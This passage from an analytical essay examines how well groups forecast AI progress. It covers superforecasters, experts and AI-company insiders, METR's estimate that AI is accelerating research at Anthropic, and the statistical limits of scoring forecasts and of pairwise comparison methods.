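In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the two groups largely agreed on relative likelihood. Both considered the Olympiad result the least likely of the four and the QuALITY result the most likely, differing only on the order of MATH and MMLU. They disagreed mainly about the overall level, with the experts' probabilities two to four times the other group's. If the institute had asked only which result was more likely, it would have missed most of the difference between the groups.

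A correct ratio can lead to a wrong date even when the anchors are real measurements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

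Suppose AI systems took 10 months to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, and an expert correctly judges that the next milestone takes people ten times as long as a 30-minute task. An analyst who uses those two anchors would predict another 10 months. If the second step is three times as hard as the first, and progress continues at the same rate, it will take 30 months. The forecast would be wrong even though the expert was right, because the analyst assumed that equal ratios of working time are equal steps in difficulty. Anchors longer than 30 minutes would reduce this error, and so would a fitted curve like Fithian's in place of a straight line.

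### How many milestones would be enough?

The number of milestones required depends on how large a difference we want to detect. On average, the tournament's superforecasters gave about 10% to the four AI outcomes and the experts about 25%. To tell whether events of a given kind happen 10% or 25% of the time, we need about 40 independent milestones by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm).

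For orderings, the number depends on how good the expert is. To show that she does better than guessing, we would need the following number of separate pairs, with no milestone used twice:

- about 20 if she gets 80% of them right
- about 47 if she gets 70% right
- about 240 if she gets 59% right, the score of the 2022 survey

Reusing milestones in several pairs reduces the number of milestones needed, but the pairs then carry less information. The published record of the analytic network process includes only two recovery forecasts that we can check, far below these numbers.

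Forty AI milestones from the same year would not be enough either, because their outcomes are not independent. If forecast errors have a correlation of only 0.1, even an unlimited number of milestones would count as no more than 10 independent ones. Researchers therefore have to spread the milestones over several fields and years. For example, setting five milestones a year for three years in each of eight fields, such as robotics, mathematics and drug discovery, would give 120 milestones in 24 groups. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and the groups are independent of each other, the 120 milestones count as 40 independent ones. The groups won't be fully independent, because a new general-purpose model or a fall in investment could affect every field, so 120 is closer to the minimum needed to match 40 independent milestones.

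The institute could run such a programme by putting the questions to its existing panel, and Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones. But they warn that good calibration on such questions may not carry over to vague long-range ones, so we could use the 120 milestones only to judge whose forecasts, or which method, to trust for the next year or two.

Even when the big questions resolve, they may provide only weak evidence about whose forecasts were better. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

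## Do experts inside AI companies forecast better?

In the 2022 tournament, subject specialists underestimated AI less than superforecasters did. If knowing the field helps, insiders should do even better, because they work with systems that outsiders haven't seen. For example, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models' scores contradict that reading, and Anthropic's staff could see those scores before outsiders could.

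*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives reasons to doubt that insiders forecast better. AI company leaders tend to be optimistic about AI, which helps them raise money, and they have no special skill in forecasting. Employees who own shares have similar incentives. Colleagues also see the same internal charts, so ten engineers at one company who agree provide much less evidence than ten people who reached the same view independently.

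The incentives don't always favour exaggeration, though. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic wrote there that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). A doubling caused by AI is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which gives the company a reason to be cautious about announcing one. It was also about to sell shares to the public, which might encourage either exaggeration or caution. Readers therefore can't correct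 for bias by assuming that companies always exaggerate by the same amount.

### Todd's scores

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress, and that AI experts did too, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

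Some of his evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. The institute wrote the questions, so he couldn't design them to suit his conclusion.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
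| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Above 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd counts three of his own forecasts as within his stated ranges and two as much too slow. However, he published these results in October 2026, and four of the five questions in the table concern the end of the year. By October, it can already be clear that a year-end forecast was too low, but it is usually too early to tell whether one was too high. For example, his median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too optimistic.

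"Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, and they were far too low only on the cybersecurity one. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of research output. A comparison that relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue will therefore make optimists look better than one that includes slower-moving quantities.

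Company leaders are harder to grade than panel members because they didn't answer a common set of questions. A grader has to decide which of their remarks in interviews and essays count as forecasts. Todd's rule of thumb also allows for a large relative error, since 18 months is three times six. A five-year forecast would mean five to 15 years if leaders underestimate waits by up to a factor of three, but five to six years if they underestimate them by up to a year. We can't tell which is right from a record of short-range claims.

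A period of rapid progress also favours anyone who predicts rapid progress. Suppose one leader has real insight and another predicts rapid progress every year, whatever the evidence. After 18 fast months, the second leader's record looks at least as good as the first's. Only a slow period could distinguish them, because the leader with insight would probably have predicted it.

The same problem affects individual successes, because with enough public predictions, someone will be right about almost any surprise. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although the proof still awaits formal validation. He names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted such progress.

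Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests that he didn't need inside information to avoid them. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between that trend and the older one. He would have been more accurate if he had extrapolated the faster trend, which anyone could have done.

### Insiders' predictions that failed

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering picture. By 4 September 2026 the site had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks, and only one had come true. Three of the four failures came from heads of AI companies:

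- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk of xAI predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one success, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI company.

Three claims are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Two AI models check its verdicts, and one of them is Grok, which Musk's own company makes.

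Vague wording also makes predictions hard to score. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but it is unclear whose code he meant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing much of the company's code by the second quarter of 2026, but that is little evidence about programmers elsewhere. Todd's rule would also have given the prediction until September 2026, a year after its own deadline. The two records therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both, leaders tend to name dates that are too early, but Todd allows a delay that the ledger counts as a failure.

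### Can people tell how much AI speeds them up?

Much of what insiders know about the pace of AI research comes from their own work. In 2025 METR tested this kind of knowledge in a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

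The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast (1/0.80) but were actually working 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19), so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. METR's later study found a small speed-up, so the slowdown in the first trial is out of date. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured speed is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

Anthropic's staff now report far larger effects. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. If they overstate their speed by the same factor as the developers in the trial, the true figure is about 8, but nobody has shown that this factor holds for other people and tools. Code output isn't a reliable check either. The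 typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Surveys of insiders can also make AI look less capable than it is. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was low but judged that the survey provided little evidence of that, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

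### An outside estimate built on inside evidence

METR then tried to measure the acceleration itself. For eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

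METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The AI Futures Project used this estimate to revise its forecasts. The table shows how much judgment each step involves.

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
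| Overall pace of progress | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR) | Judgment of most of METR's project staff |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | METR's guess |
| Acceleration due to AI alone | 1.7 times | AI Futures Project's calculation from METR's figures |

The first row is the closest to a measurement, but it too depends on the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible reason is that METR's figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, which would make Anthropic's recent growth look faster. Earlier in 2026, Todd similarly suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have been catching up. He also suggested an unusually large increase in training compute as an explanation, but METR is confident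 that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

METR labels its main conclusions "subjective". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. According to METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, the estimate could be too high because the benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, or too low because some growth rates have risen again recently.

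Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying the details could help other companies go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but outsiders then have to trust METR's judgment.

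Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, noticed that the staff's figure of 12 roughly fits METR's estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling. If half of progress comes from better software and half from more computing power, and only the software half speeds up, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, researchers must work 3² = 9 times as fast. She raises her estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find.

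The match is less impressive if we apply the same formula to METR's whole range. Researchers would have to work about 2.6 times as fast to produce an overall pace of 1.3 times, and 25 times as fast to produce a pace of 3 times. Any self-report between those figures would have seemed to confirm the estimate. METR had also seen the surveys and interviews before it reached its conclusion, so the two numbers aren't independent.

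### The November revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call METR's report the biggest reason for their new forecasts. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026, even with the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the one who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving by just before 2029.

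Their 1.7 is close to what we get by raising METR's 2 to the power of 0.8, which assigns 80% of the acceleration to AI on a logarithmic scale. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would give results from 1.2 to 2.4, so the revision depends heavily on where in that range the true value lies.

They tried three methods. When they kept only the runs of their model that match the 1.7, the median date was February 2027. Extrapolating the level of automation at Anthropic gave late 2027, and extrapolating the staff's self-reported speed-up gave mid-2028. They warn that the self-reports may overstate the speed-up, although these gave the latest date. The agreement on 2027 or soon after is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods use information from one company. When a model gives an estimate less than a 4% chance, the estimate, the model or both may be wrong.

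Data from other companies suggest the opposite. Naam bases his case against the benchmarks on internal figures from OpenAI and Google. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it has not published figures in comparable detail. METR's estimate and Naam's conclusion could both be true, since METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and Naam is writing about messier ones. But insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic could both report accurately what they see and still reach different forecasts.

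### What pairwise comparison could show

Pairwise comparison can show where insiders and outsiders disagree, if the analyst looks at each group's answers before pooling them. In this invented example, both groups compare how far off three milestones are, in household robots, AI research and coding. The groups agree about robots, but insiders expect the research and coding milestones in half the time that outsiders do, perhaps because those milestones resemble the insiders' own work.

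| How many times as far off? | Outsiders | Insiders | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots compared with research | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Robots compared with coding | 4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Research compared with coding | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The insiders' ratios are twice the outsiders' in the two comparisons that involve robots, and the two groups' ratios are equal in the third. The analyst can ask both groups what they know about robots that leads them to give different ratios. The pooled column, which contains geometric means, doesn't show this disagreement.

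The consistency ratio is the same in all three columns, about 0.018. This is no coincidence. If a shared bias multiplies the expected wait for milestone i by bᵢ, an answer aᵢⱼ becomes

aᵢⱼ × bᵢ / bⱼ

When the analyst compares a chain of answers from i to j to k with the direct answer from i to k, the factor bⱼ cancels. The bias multiplies both by bᵢ / bₖ, so they are exactly as inconsistent as they would be without it. In matrix terms, the bias changes neither λmax nor the consistency ratio. Adding more insiders with the same bias would not help the test detect it.

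If insiders halve their estimate of every wait, including the wait for robots, even comparing them with other groups won't reveal it, because all the ratios stay the same. An analyst should therefore ask for dates separately, and also for the order of the milestones, because an insider may know well what comes next but be too optimistic about when.

The choice of anchor item can reverse the effect of a bias. Suppose AI systems reach the coding milestone after one year, and the analyst uses that time as the anchor. The outsiders' weights then imply that robots are about 4.6 years away, and the insiders' weights imply about 9.2 years. The insiders' optimism about coding makes them look pessimistic about robots, although both groups expected robots at the same time.

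Seed questions can reveal biases that the consistency ratio misses, and the analyst can weight experts by their scores on these questions. But an Anthropic employee could score well on questions about next quarter's benchmarks because she has seen an unreleased model, which is little evidence that she can forecast 2035. The questions should also cover other companies' products, chip supply, robotics and the use of AI in ordinary firms, and some should be ones where progress was slower than optimists expected.

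She should also limit the weight she gives any one company. If the errors of 50 colleagues have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about two independent experts. Five insiders from five companies, whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, count as almost three.

### What would settle the question

Researchers would have to separate what insiders know from how they judge it. They could ask three groups the same questions on the same day: employees of several AI companies, outsiders who have read those companies' internal data under a confidentiality agreement, and outsiders with only public information. If the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third, the advantage would come from the data. If employees named earlier dates than outsiders with the same data, and the outsiders turned out to be right, the employees would be biased toward early dates.

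METR's team was roughly comparable to the second group. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, but most of the project staff came to believe in a doubling after seeing the evidence. This suggests that access matters a lot. However, the team also spent eleven weeks working closely with Anthropic's researchers, and no later event has yet confirmed its estimate.

A comparison of forecasters inside and outside AI companies would need dozens of fairly unrelated questions and would have to run long enough to include a period of slow progress. The companies could test much sooner how well their staff judge the time AI saves them. Anthropic could choose at random which research tasks its employees do without AI for a few weeks, ask them how much time AI saved on the others, and publish their estimates with the measured savings. It would not have to reveal what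 the tasks were.
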